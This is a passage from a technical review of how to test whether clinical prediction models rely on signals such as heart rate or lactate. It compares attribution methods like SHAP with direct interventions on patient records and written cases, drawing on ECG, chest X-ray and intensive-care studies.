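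Published work often reports "SHAP" without specifying the version. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes that the original definition was conditional, but the original experiments used marginal filling because it is easier to compute. The most common implementation today is also marginal.

### True to the model or true to the data

Marginal filling can produce unrealistic inputs, unlike anything in the training data. If the analyst keeps H = 1 and draws R from all patients, about one draw in six falls below −1. Among real patients with H = 1, only about one in 740 breathes that slowly. In a full patient record, marginal filling could pair one patient's systolic blood pressure of 90 with another's diastolic pressure of 100, which is physically impossible. Unrealistic inputs do no harm in the two-input model, because its formula ignores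 R. But a neural network's output for such a patient could be almost anything, since nothing in training constrained it, and the SHAP score averages these outputs in with the rest.

Conditional filling mostly avoids this problem, but it gives credit to inputs the model doesn't use if they are correlated with inputs it does use. Suppose the two rates, H and R, were equal for every patient, and one model computed 2H while another computed 2R. For a patient with H = R = 1, conditional filling gives each input a score of 1 in both models, so the analyst could not tell which input either model uses. Marginal filling gives H and R scores of 2 and 0 in the first model and 0 and 2 in the second, but only by running the models on inputs where the two rates differ, which never happens in a real patient.

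Janzing and colleagues favour marginal filling because the analyst intervenes on the algorithm's inputs, not on the patient, so replacing one input leaves the others unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this work as one of several demonstrations that conditional filling can give large scores to completely irrelevant features. Chen and colleagues, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), argue that neither method is better in general. An analyst who wants to know how a model will respond to changed inputs should use marginal filling, which is true to the model. A biologist looking for any measurement that carries information about a disease may prefer conditional filling, which is true to the data.

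The marginal version is better for testing reliance, because it always gives a score of zero to a signal that the model ignores. The conditional version doesn't measure total reliance, because it fills in inputs from their correlations with other inputs, regardless of which input affects which. For example, it fills in a heart rate based on the respiratory rate even if breathing has no effect on the heart.

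### Equal scores, different reliance

Even marginal scores can be identical for models that rely on a signal very differently. Suppose one alarm goes off when heart rate and lactate are both high, and another goes off when either is high. A patient has high values of both, and the reference patient has low values of both. To compute the scores, we replace the reference values with the patient's one at a time and average each input's effect over the two possible orders. The first alarm goes off only after both values are replaced, and the second goes off after the first replacement, but each input scores ½ for both alarms. Lowering the patient's heart rate alone would turn off the first alarm but not the second.

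SHAP scores can mislead even when a model has only one input. In the model at the end of the previous section, the output is M², where M is the standardised heart rate, and the average output over the population is 1. A patient with M = 1 also has an output of 1, so heart rate gets a SHAP score of 0, even though setting M to 2 would raise the output to 4. For a patient with M = 0.5, a faster heart rate would raise the predicted risk, but the score is −0.75, which an analyst might take to mean the opposite.

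Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such cases are possible for almost any behaviour an analyst might ask about. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness is as described above, but with the average output over the reference distribution in place of the baseline's output. By linearity they mean that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score is the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

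A heart-rate example shows how the proof works. Suppose the patient's heart rate is 110, the baseline is 70, and the analyst wants to know what happens between 100 and 120. Consider three models:

- Model A returns 2 throughout this range.
- Model B rises steadily from 1 to 3.
- Model C falls steadily from 3 to 1.

All three models return 2 at a heart rate of 110. Below 100, let each model follow a straight line that reaches 0 at a rate of 70. Heart rate is the only input, so by completeness its score is 2 − 0 = 2 in each model. The analyst can't tell from this score whether a slightly faster heart rate would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the lines reached 2 at a rate of 70 instead, the score would be 0 for all three.

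The theorem generalises this. Take any two behaviours near the patient's value, and any rule for deciding between them from the score alone. The rule's specificity can be no higher than one minus its sensitivity, which is what an analyst could achieve by tossing a coin. The proof needs two assumptions:

1. The patient's value has an interval around it in which the question makes sense, and the reference distribution puts some weight outside that interval. One training example is enough.
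2. The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave as specified near the patient and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The second assumption fails for linear models, where most attribution methods give the right answer. The theorem also doesn't cover the plain gradient, because it lacks completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is perfectly reliable for small enough changes.

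The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including some that real training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average behaviour and trained models. They first analysed a simple family of models, x ↦ axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable reference distribution, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, altered one feature at a time within 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the change in output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients, and related methods that fit or average the model's behaviour close to the example, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets contained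 patient records (the tabular ones included wine, chess and abalone), so how often SHAP fails on clinical models is still unknown.

The theorem shows that a score near zero is not, in general, safe evidence that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that made this inference, taking Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups can avoid this problem. In the two-input model, scoring heart rate and respiratory rate as one group gives the pair a score of 2 under either kind of filling, but this doesn't show which of them the model uses.

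### Twelve methods on electrocardiograms

*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, *European Heart Journal – Digital Health*, 2026) tested 12 attribution methods on ECG models. The dataset held 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at one Dutch hospital. Each ECG was a median beat, a single representative heartbeat computed from a 10-second recording. Nearly all of the ECGs were used for training, and the test set had 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients. The researchers trained 90 networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses, with different random starting weights. The mean AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis, so poor classifiers can't explain the attribution results.

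They first compared the heatmaps that different methods produced for the same network and ECG. Correlations between mathematically similar methods were sometimes as high as 0.96, but correlations between families of methods were low. A researcher who publishes a heatmap from one method could therefore have published a very different one by choosing another. The low correlations alone don't show that any of the methods is wrong, because they measure different things.

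Arends and colleagues next compared heatmaps from networks that differed only in their starting weights. The average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods. The extremes were 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input. They treat this as a lack of consistency but acknowledge that different starting weights can lead to different and equally valid internal representations. The low correlations may therefore partly reflect the Rashomon effect, because a faithful method should give different heatmaps for two equally accurate networks that rely on different parts of the heartbeat.

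Their third test is harder to dismiss. They took a network trained to detect atrial fibrillation and replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A heatmap that reflects what the network has learned should stop resembling the original. For most methods the correlation with the original fell to nearly zero, but for saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation some correlation remained even when every layer was random. Part of those heatmaps must therefore come from the ECG or the network's architecture. This may also help explain why SmoothGrad was so consistent across retrained networks.

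In the fourth test, an intervention, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring 1% of each ECG with values interpolated from neighbouring points plus a little noise, and repeated this until they had altered 30% of the trace. If an attribution method had found what the network relies on, performance should have fallen sharply.

| Method used to choose the points | AUROC after altering 30% of the ECG |
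|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Saliency, Gradient×Input, DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad did best on this test although it had failed the previous one, so passing one test of faithfulness does not guarantee passing another. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, did worst. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) had earlier ranked Grad-CAM best of 11 methods by a large margin. However, two of the paper's three measures assessed whether the highest scores fell in the expected place on the trace, not whether the network relied on that place.

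The noise itself may have caused some of the effect in the fourth test, especially for methods whose high scores are scattered over the whole trace. A sham edit that altered randomly chosen points would measure how much. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* includes such a comparison for a different model. Removing the 20% of features with the highest scores lowered the model's confidence by 42.6%, while removing randomly chosen features lowered it by 12.4%. The high-scoring features in that study clearly included some that the model used.

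Even a faithful heatmap shows only which parts of the trace affected the network's output, not which physiological signal the network used. Arends and colleagues point out that a highlighted T-wave, the bump that follows each heartbeat's main spike, might mean that the network uses the wave's height, its shape or the length of the QT interval that ends with it. Heart rate is even harder to identify from a heatmap, because no single spot on the trace represents it. Two of the nine diagnoses were a slow and a fast heart rhythm, but a network can't measure the spacing between beats from a single beat. It presumably relied on features that change with heart rate, such as the length of the intervals within the beat.

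### A causal test on chest X-rays

To score a heatmap properly, a tester needs to know which part of the input the model really relied on. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used image editing to find out. They studied six models that answer written questions about images. Their X-rays came from three public datasets in which experts had drawn boxes around findings, and each question asked whether there was evidence of a particular finding. A question had to pass three filters before they used it to judge heatmaps:

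1. The model answers the question correctly.
2. An image-editing network removes the finding from inside the expert's box, and the model changes its answer.
3. The editing network alters the image outside the box instead, and the model keeps its answer.

The third filter serves the same purpose as a sham edit. Without it, a model that changes its answer after any edit would appear to rely on the box.

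The filters left 3,940 samples, counting each model's direct and step-by-step answers separately. Xiong and colleagues compared the regions highlighted by 11 existing methods with the experts' boxes. Their main measure was overlap, the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the highlighted region that lies inside the expert's box, and recall is the share of the box that the method highlighted. The table gives averages over the six models' direct answers, in percent. MedFocus is the researchers' own method.

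| Method | Overlap, ImaGenome | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome | Overlap, VinDR-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.24 | 39.25 | 99.90 | 7.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.47 | 44.81 | 80.62 | 8.53 |
| Occlusion | 22.16 | 60.25 | 36.72 | 13.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.71 | 46.39 | 13.45 | 9.38 |
| MedFocus | 54.28 | 64.65 | 80.06 | 14.86 |

Gradient-weighted attention, the best of the existing methods on ImaGenome, gets its score by highlighting almost the whole image. Its recall is nearly 100% and its overlap nearly equals its precision, as would happen with a box drawn around the entire image. Integrated gradients instead miss most of the relevant region. A better cut-off for turning scores into boxes raised their average overlap across the three datasets from 13.24% to 26.40%, still well below the 37.93% for MedFocus.

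MedFocus is itself an intervention, because it blacks out one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung or the heart's outline, and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. The researchers checked that blacking out the selected region had a much larger effect than blacking out a region of the same size elsewhere. Some of its lead on ImaGenome may come from using the anatomical regions defined in that dataset. On VinDR-CXR, it beat occlusion, an older method that also covers parts of the image, by only 1.24 points.

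A low overlap doesn't prove that a heatmap is unfaithful. The filters establish that the answer depends on something inside the box, but it may depend on only a corner of the box, and a heatmap that marked just that corner would score badly. The samples are also few and selected. Only 4.9% of the questions passed all three filters for Lingshu-7B, a medical model, and 2.3% for the general-purpose model it is based on. Some of the rest failed because the model answered incorrectly, and editing errors may account for others. But even correct answers often failed the test of whether they depended on the region an expert would point to, and the benchmark can't show how well heatmaps work in those cases.

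### When scores and interventions agree

Agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they are right. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of interventions inside GPT-2 Small, a language model. They split the model's internal state into thousands of features, trained a small neural network to predict from them whether a film review was positive, and scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. Then they changed the features one at a time and measured how much each change shifted the language model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful". The three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at no more than 0.28. None of the methods predicted the direction of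 the effects better than chance. Part of the mismatch may come from the design, because the scores explained the small network's output while the interventions measured changes in the language model's output.

The most encouraging result for attribution comes from time series. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to forecast simulated series whose causes they knew. They averaged the size of a gradient-based score over many examples and took the highest-scoring past values as the causes of each series. This recovered the true causes as well as or better than established methods. They also prove that, for an ideal forecaster, an input has a nonzero average squared gradient exactly when it is a true cause, under these conditions:

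- No hidden factor creates a false association between a series and something that doesn't cause it.
- Causes take at least one time step to act.
- The forecaster sees far enough back to include every cause.
- No effects cancel out exactly.

This is indirect evidence about reliance, because the comparison is with the simulator's causes, not with interventions on the trained network. Still, the method could hardly have found the right causes unless the network relied on them and the scores reflected that. Hospital data would often violate the conditions, because doctors give drugs for reasons the record leaves out, and if nurses chart vital signs hourly, a drug that acts within minutes appears to act instantly. Averaging also removes the sign of the scores, so they could show that insulin affects glucose but not whether it raises or lowers it.

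Attribution scores are most likely to match the effects of interventions when the model is additive, meaning that each input contributes separately to the output. An input's marginal SHAP score then exactly equals the patient's output minus the average output when the tester draws that input from the reference population. In the two-input model, heart rate's score of 2 matches the drop of 2 in log-odds when H is set to 0. Logistic regression is additive on the log-odds scale, and a network trained on a few well-behaved inputs may come close. For a nonlinear model, the gradient predicts the effect of small changes well. Scores become less dependable when inputs interact, and as the change of interest gets larger or the baseline moves away from the value the tester has in mind.

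Attribution is mainly useful as a screen for deciding where to intervene. Altering the thousands of numbers in an ECG one by one would be laborious, but a single backward pass scores them all and suggests which to alter. Developers have also used SHAP to find errors, including one in a glucose model that had learned the wrong effect of insulin. A high score is a reason to run an intervention, but a low score is not a good reason to skip one, particularly when misuse of the signal would be dangerous.

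Attribution scores save no computation over direct testing when the tester already has a particular signal in mind. Bilodeau and colleagues estimated SHAP from 100 background examples and 500 subsets of the inputs in their experiments on tabular data. They also calculated how many runs of the model on randomly altered inputs it would take to detect reliance directly. In their example, they assume that the output never changes by more than the input does, and the test is whether changing the inputs by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For ten inputs at once, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases where it can, with no false alarms. By the same formula, five runs would detect 92% of such cases for a single input.

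## Setting a value in a patient's record

The most direct test uses a table of patients' records, with one row per patient and one column per input. To test whether a sepsis model relies on heart rate, the tester runs the model on the table and saves the outputs. The tester then overwrites the heart-rate column, runs the same model again, and subtracts each patient's old output from the new one. The model has to stay frozen between runs because a retrained one might learn to get the same information from another column. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal state, so an outside auditor can run it on a commercial product that returns only a risk.

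The tester can give every patient the same heart rate, such as 80 beats per minute, or shift each patient's rate by the same amount, such as 20. Giving everyone a rate of 80 lowers some rates and raises others, so the changes in output may cancel out in an average. A shift avoids this by moving every rate in the same direction.

### Summarising the changes

A test on 1,000 patients produces 1,000 differences. Testers have several ways to summarise them:

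- The mean change is the average of the differences.
- The flip rate is the share of patients whose predicted class changes, for example from high risk to low risk.
- Sign agreement is the share of cases in which the output moves in the direction that a stated reference gives. The reference might be a clinician's judgement that a slower heart should lower the predicted risk.
- A dose-response curve plots the output at several values of the signal.

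Suppose the tester lowers every patient's heart rate by one standard deviation in the two-input model, f(H, R) = 2H. The log-odds fall by 2 for everyone, so the mean change is −2 and sign agreement with the clinician is 100%. The flip rate depends on the threshold as well as the model. If "high risk" means a probability above 50%, the patients who flip are those with H between 0 and 1, about 34% of a normally distributed population. If it means a probability above 95%, only about 6% flip, although the model relies on heart rate just as much. The flip rate also leaves out any change that stays on one side of the threshold, so with a threshold of 50% it includes a drop from 51% to 49% but not one from 49% to 2%.

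Dose-response curves can reveal effects that a single edit misses. For the SIRS patient with a heart rate of 110, changing the rate to 100 has no effect, but a curve from 60 to 140 has a step just above 90. For a model whose output is M², changing M from −1 to 1 leaves the output at 1, but a curve between those values drops to 0 at M = 0, which shows that the model uses M.

### Opposite effects in different patients

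A higher blood pressure might lower the predicted risk for a patient in shock and raise it for a patient with a brain haemorrhage. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of patient and the effects are equally large, the mean change is zero. The average dose-response curve, which statisticians call a partial dependence plot, would then be flat.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, propose plotting a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. They demonstrate the problem with 1,000 simulated cases, generated from the formula

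Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ · [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the square bracket equals 1 if X₃ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Raising X₂ by 1 therefore raises Y by 5 in half the cases and lowers it by 5 in the other half. They trained a model on these data, and its average curve for X₂ was almost flat, even though its individual curves rose or fell steeply. The mean absolute change, which ignores the sign of each difference, would also have revealed the effect.

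The same thing happened with real data on Boston house prices. The average curve for the age of an area's homes was largely flat, but the predicted price rose with age in some areas and fell in others, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices. When Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by number of rooms, the rising curves tended to belong to areas with larger homes. A tester who finds opposite effects in patients can colour the curves by diagnosis or treatment to look for the cause.

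### Direct and total reliance

Overwriting one column and leaving the others unchanged measures direct reliance. For the patient with H = 1 and R = 1 in the two-input model, setting R to 0 with H fixed leaves the log-odds at 2.0. The test shows whether the software's output depends on the number in the respiratory-rate column.

A clinician may instead want to know what the model would have predicted if the patient had been breathing more slowly. The patient's heart might then have been slower too, and the model would have responded to that. Suppose that respiratory rate affects this patient's heart rate as follows:

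H = 0.8R + 0.2

The 0.2 is the part of this patient's heart rate that respiratory rate doesn't account for, and it stays the same when R changes. Setting R to 0 now lowers H to 0.2, so the log-odds fall from 2.0 to 0.4. The model's total reliance on respiratory rate for this change is −1.6, all of it through heart rate.

Unlike the direct result, the total result depends on assumptions about the body: that breathing affects heart rate, that the effect is 0.8, and that the remaining 0.2 would not have changed. A correlation of 0.8 can't establish any of these. If a fever speeds up both rates and neither affects the other, slowing the patient's breathing leaves H at 1, and total reliance is zero. If breathing accounts for half of the slope and fever for the other half, H falls to 0.6 and the log-odds to 1.2. The records could look the same in all three cases. A slope taken from records can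 even have the wrong sign, as it would for ventilation and carbon dioxide in the surgical cases Syed studied.

Pearl ranks causal claims in three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened to a particular case under other conditions. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) points out that data from a lower level generally do not determine answers at a higher one. A claim about what this patient's heart rate would have been is a counterfactual, and hospital records contain only associations.

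A tester can make the assumptions explicit by writing a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each quantity as a function of its causes. *From Signals to Causes* (Das and Tan, 2026) sketches one for lung cancer. Smoking affects a hidden disease state, which affects the CT scan, and the scanner affects the scan but not the disease. Changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" in a record and keeping the same scan tests direct reliance on the smoking entry. Testing total reliance would require the scan that the patient would have had without smoking. The framework is conceptual, so a tester would still have to find the equations for real patients.

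### Unrealistic combinations

A patient in shock might have a mean arterial pressure of 50 mmHg, a heart rate of 130, little urine output and a lactate of 6 mmol/L. If the tester changes only the lactate, to a normal value of 1, the new record may be unrealistic, like the mismatched records that marginal filling creates.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) explains how changing one value in a record can make an irrelevant input look important. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended on x₁ but not on x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two, and trained random forests on 200 cases each. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which divides the cases into boxes and predicts the average outcome in each box. Where there were training data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. But no training cases combined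 a high x₁ with a low x₂, so each tree's prediction for that combination came from whichever cases were in the same box, and those varied from tree to tree. Changing x₂ alone can move a case to a combination that was absent from the training data, where the forest's output can change a lot.

In another simulation, with ten inputs and 2,000 cases, two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 ranked above three others that had exactly the same effect on the outcome. This happened with random forests and neural networks but not with linear models. The test correctly shows that the trained function's output changes at those combinations of values, but it overstates how much the correlated inputs matter for real patients, whose records don't contain such combinations. *RHALE* (2023) notes that ICE curves have the same weakness when inputs are correlated.

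Checking that each value lies in a plausible range is the easiest safeguard, but it isn't enough, because a lactate of 1 can be plausible on its own but implausible given the patient's other values. In the two-input model, patients with H = 1 have an average R of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. About 9% of them have an R below 0, so setting R to 0 is reasonable, but setting it to −1 is not.

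The tester can also restrict the test to small steps. Accumulated local effects (ALE) divide the signal's range into narrow intervals. For the patients whose values fall in each interval, the tester sets the value to the interval's lower end and then its upper end, and averages the difference in the model's output. Adding up these averages gives a curve. No value changes much, so the edited records stay close to real ones. But each part of the curve describes different patients, so the curve can't show how one patient's risk would change if a lactate of 6 became 1.

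A joint edit changes related signals together, for example by giving the patient in shock a normal lactate, blood pressure, heart rate and urine output. The record then looks like that of someone who has recovered, but the change in the model's prediction measures its reliance on all four signals together, so it does not show how much lactate contributed.

The tester can also borrow a value from a donor, another patient who resembles this one in every other respect. If no exact match exists, they can predict lactate from the other columns, calculate how far a donor's lactate lies above or below its predicted value, and add that difference to this patient's predicted lactate. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that this can still produce values outside the range of the data. To prevent this, they convert each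 column to ranks and the ranks to a normal distribution before borrowing, then convert back. They prove that the edited records then have the same distribution as real ones if the converted columns are jointly normal.

Borrowing values measures only the information unique to a signal, as Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge. If the correlation between heart rate and respiratory rate were 0.99 instead of 0.8, a donor with the same respiratory rate would have nearly the same heart rate, typically within about 0.2 standard deviations. The edits would hardly change the output of the model 2H, and a tester might conclude that heart rate was unimportant to the model even though it uses nothing else. Hooker and Mentch also suggest removing the column and retraining, but that tests a new model rather than the existing one.

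None of these remedies is best in every respect. A large edit to one signal addresses a clear question but produces an unrealistic record. The safer edits keep the record more realistic, but they test only smaller changes or groups of signals. If no real patient resembles the edited record, the tester should report that along with the result.

### Substitutes and null results

Suppose a model's log-odds are twice the higher of the two standardised rates:

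f(H, R) = 2 · max(H, R)

| H | R | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the patient with H = 1 and R = 1, lowering either rate to 0 has no effect, because the other keeps the maximum at 1. A tester who lowered one rate at a time could conclude that the model uses neither. Lowering both to 0 takes the log-odds from 2 to 0. Raising H to 2 would show that the model relies on H, because the log-odds would rise to 4. Lowering H to 0 for a patient with H = 1 and R = 0 would also show this, because the log-odds would fall from 2 to 0.

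Many columns in a patient's record can substitute for others. A record may include the latest, highest and average heart rate over a day, and mean arterial pressure can be estimated from the systolic and diastolic pressures. Testing every pair of columns soon becomes laborious, since 30 columns make 435 pairs. It is more practical to group the columns that describe the same signal, edit each group as a whole, and then extend the edit to other groups that could stand in for that signal, such as signs of poor circulation for lactate.

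A null result therefore licenses only a narrow conclusion: for the patients and values tested, with the stated inputs held fixed, the output did not depend on this column. To support the broader claim that a model does not rely on heart rate, the tester would need to:

- try values in both directions, including extreme ones;
- include patients whose other signals are normal, so that no substitute hides the effect;
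- edit the likely substitutes together with heart rate;
- confirm that the edited value reached the model, since some software fills in or recalculates columns before running it.

A test on a small sample of patients can miss rare flips. If the decision flips for none of 300 randomly chosen patients, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit). That rate may be acceptable for some uses, but across 100,000 patients it means about 1,000 changed decisions.

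### The value and the fact that someone measured it

A lactate result exists only because someone ordered the test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied such orders in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, the presence of an order, regardless of the result, was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

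For example, patients with a normal white-cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival of 85.4%. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their counts were abnormal, with 93.0% survival for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. The patients doctors see in the middle of the night are mostly sick, so a test at that hour is a bad sign whatever the result. The time between tests was also linked to survival, which was 78.9% for patients with a normal count taken less than a day after their previous one, and 95.3% for patients with a high count taken at least a year after. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting, such as whether the patient was staying in hospital, explained some but not all of the pattern by hour. The number of tests is informative too. In Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), *Hidden in plain sight*, patients in a severely ill class had laboratory results on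 about five times as many days as patients in the healthiest class.

A model trained on these records can rely on the result, the order, or both. Many datasets store an unmeasured lactate as −1, so a single column contains both kinds of information. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds if lactate is above 2 mmol/L and 0.5 if anyone ordered the test:

| Entry in the lactate column | Contribution to the log-odds |
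|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 |
| −1 (not measured) | 0 |

Changing a lactate value from 4.2 to 1.1 tests reliance on the value, because someone ordered the test in both cases. Changing 1.1 to −1 tests reliance on whether the test was ordered. Changing 4.2 to −1, which a tester might think of as "removing lactate", tests both at once. If the dataset has separate columns for the time of a test or the number of tests, the tester should edit those too. Otherwise the record will show a normal lactate but still contain four urgent tests in one night.

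Shahin and colleagues prove that the information in the data can't be divided in a similar way using records alone. An analyst may want to know how much of lactate's information about mortality comes from its value and how much from the decision to order the test. The answer depends on the lactate levels of untested patients, which can't be determined from the records when doctors order tests because they suspect an abnormal result. In one small example, two populations would produce identical records, but lactate and ordering together carry 0.247 bits of information about the outcome in one and 0.556 bits in the other. Coding unmeasured values as −1 doesn't help, because the lactate column then also shows whether anyone ordered the test.

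This limit applies to total reliance but not to direct reliance, which a tester can measure by running the model on any combination of entries. If the patient's lactate had been normal at noon, a doctor might not have repeated the test at 4 pm, and the record would have been shorter. To predict the model's output for that record, the tester has to know how doctors decide what to order as well as how the body works.

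Comparing flags and deaths across hospitals does not solve this, even though biology is the same everywhere and ordering habits differ. Shahin and colleagues give an example in which patients flagged as high risk die more often at one hospital than at another, 77.3% against 67.6%. The disease may be equally deadly at both, with more of the flagged patients at the first truly having sepsis, or the flags may be equally accurate and the care different. Both explanations produce the same records of flags and deaths, so more records of this kind cannot show which is right. The problem is smaller for tests that nearly every patient gets, such as a complete blood count on admission to intensive care, because the presence of such a test is only weak evidence of what the doctor suspected.

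### Four edits in intensive care

*Vital Trace* applies fixed edits of this kind to a system built on language models. The system predicts whether a patient in intensive care will soon need vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), breathing support or kidney support. It also predicts general deterioration, defined as needing any of the three. At each step, it selects relevant rules from a list of 21, predicts the risks, checks them against the rules and updates a short memory of the patient's condition. The evaluation used 1,000 intensive-care stays from each of two databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU.

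| Scenario | When it applies | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 65 | Set it to 75 |
| Lactate | Lactate rising | Mark the trend as stable and cap the value at 2.0 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, high or rising | Set it to 80% of baseline, but no lower than 0.8, and mark the trend as stable |
| Breathing | Oxygen saturation below 92%, or respiratory rate above 24 | Set saturation to 95 or respiratory rate to 20 |

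Every edit makes the patient look better, so the reference direction is always down. The directional score is the share of valid checks in which the predicted risk falls, which is a form of sign agreement. The researchers compared the full system with a single language model and with several language models exchanging free text. Four of the underlying models appear in all three arrangements:

| Underlying model | Single model, MIMIC-IV | Free-text group, MIMIC-IV | Full system, MIMIC-IV | Full system, eICU |
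|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.684 | 0.756 | 0.792 | 0.786 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.641 | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.807 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.713 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.832 |
| Meditron-70B | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.817 | 0.823 |

The full system had the highest score with every model, and the ordering was the same on eICU. Even for the best result on MIMIC-IV, 0.852, the risk did not fall in about one check in seven. *Vital Trace* reports scores of at least 79.2%, which is correct for MIMIC-IV, but the lowest score on eICU was 78.6%.

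These scores are good evidence that the edited entries affect the output, but weaker evidence that the system relies on any particular signal. The score pools the four scenarios, so a system that didn't use creatinine could still do well if the kidney scenario was uncommon. Two of the edits change a trend along with a value. A fall in predicted risk from 80% to 79% counts as much as a fall from 80% to 20%. All the edits improve the patient's condition, so a system whose predicted risk fell after any edit would get a perfect score. Edits that make the patient worse would detect this, as would sham edits.

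The test is also partly circular, because it partly measures whether the system follows the rules its designers wrote. A mean arterial pressure below 65 activates one of these rules, and setting the pressure to 75 deactivates it. The rule increases the instability score in the system's memory and is linked to the risk of needing vasopressors. Rising lactate, rising creatinine, low oxygen saturation and fast breathing also activate rules. Confirming that the system follows its rules is useful, but it doesn't show how the system would respond to a change that doesn't activate or deactivate any rule, such as a fall in pressure from 64 to 50.

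A model can get a high directional score without predicting well. A bedside score that added one point for each abnormality in the table of edits would fall after every complete correction, so its directional score could reach 100% however poorly it predicted. In the eICU evaluation, the full system running on ClinicalCamel-70B had the highest directional score, 0.844, but its average AUROC was only 0.544. With Llama-3.3-70B, the directional score was slightly lower, at 0.832, but the AUROC was 0.637.

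Whether the risk *should* fall depends on the rest of the record. A pressure of 75 is reassuring if the patient is maintaining it unaided, but if the patient is already on a high dose of a vasopressor, it may mean only that the drug is working, and the predicted risk of needing vasopressors should stay high. A drop in respiratory rate from 30 to 20 may be a sign of recovery, or of exhaustion in someone who is about to need a ventilator. The edit also changes only the current entries, leaving the system's memory of earlier instability in place, and the system can use that memory as a substitute for the edited signal. After hours of low pressure, a small response to one good reading might be appropriate.

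Testers can therefore reasonably assume that risk should fall when an edit shows an obvious recovery, but not for every record. A better standard would be the judgment of clinicians who see the original and edited records, but not the system's predictions, and say whether the risk should fall, rise or stay the same. Testers could then report sign agreement separately for each signal, leave out records on which the clinicians disagree, and report both the size and direction of the change.

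## Changing the findings in a written case

The input to a language model is often text, such as a referral letter or a nurse's notes, in which a vital sign appears as a phrase. To change the heart rate, the tester has to rewrite that phrase, which causes problems that don't arise with a table of numbers.

An edit may be incomplete, because a note that gives a pulse of 120 in one line may describe the patient as "tachycardic" in another. If the tester changes only the number, the case contradicts itself, and a model whose answer stays the same may be relying on "tachycardic". Deleting a phrase is also different from reversing it. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, point out that removing "no chest pain" makes the finding unavailable but does not assert that the patient has chest pain.

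The edit also changes more than the signal. Replacing "heart racing at 120" with "pulse 80 and regular" lowers the heart rate, but it also swaps an informal phrase for a clinical one and adds information about the rhythm.

Finally, a language model can give different answers to the same case on different runs, because it usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution. The tester can turn this sampling off, or run each version of the case many times and compare the distributions of answers. Turning sampling off requires fewer runs, but the model's users may have it on, so the result may not apply to them.

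### Respiratory findings in two directions

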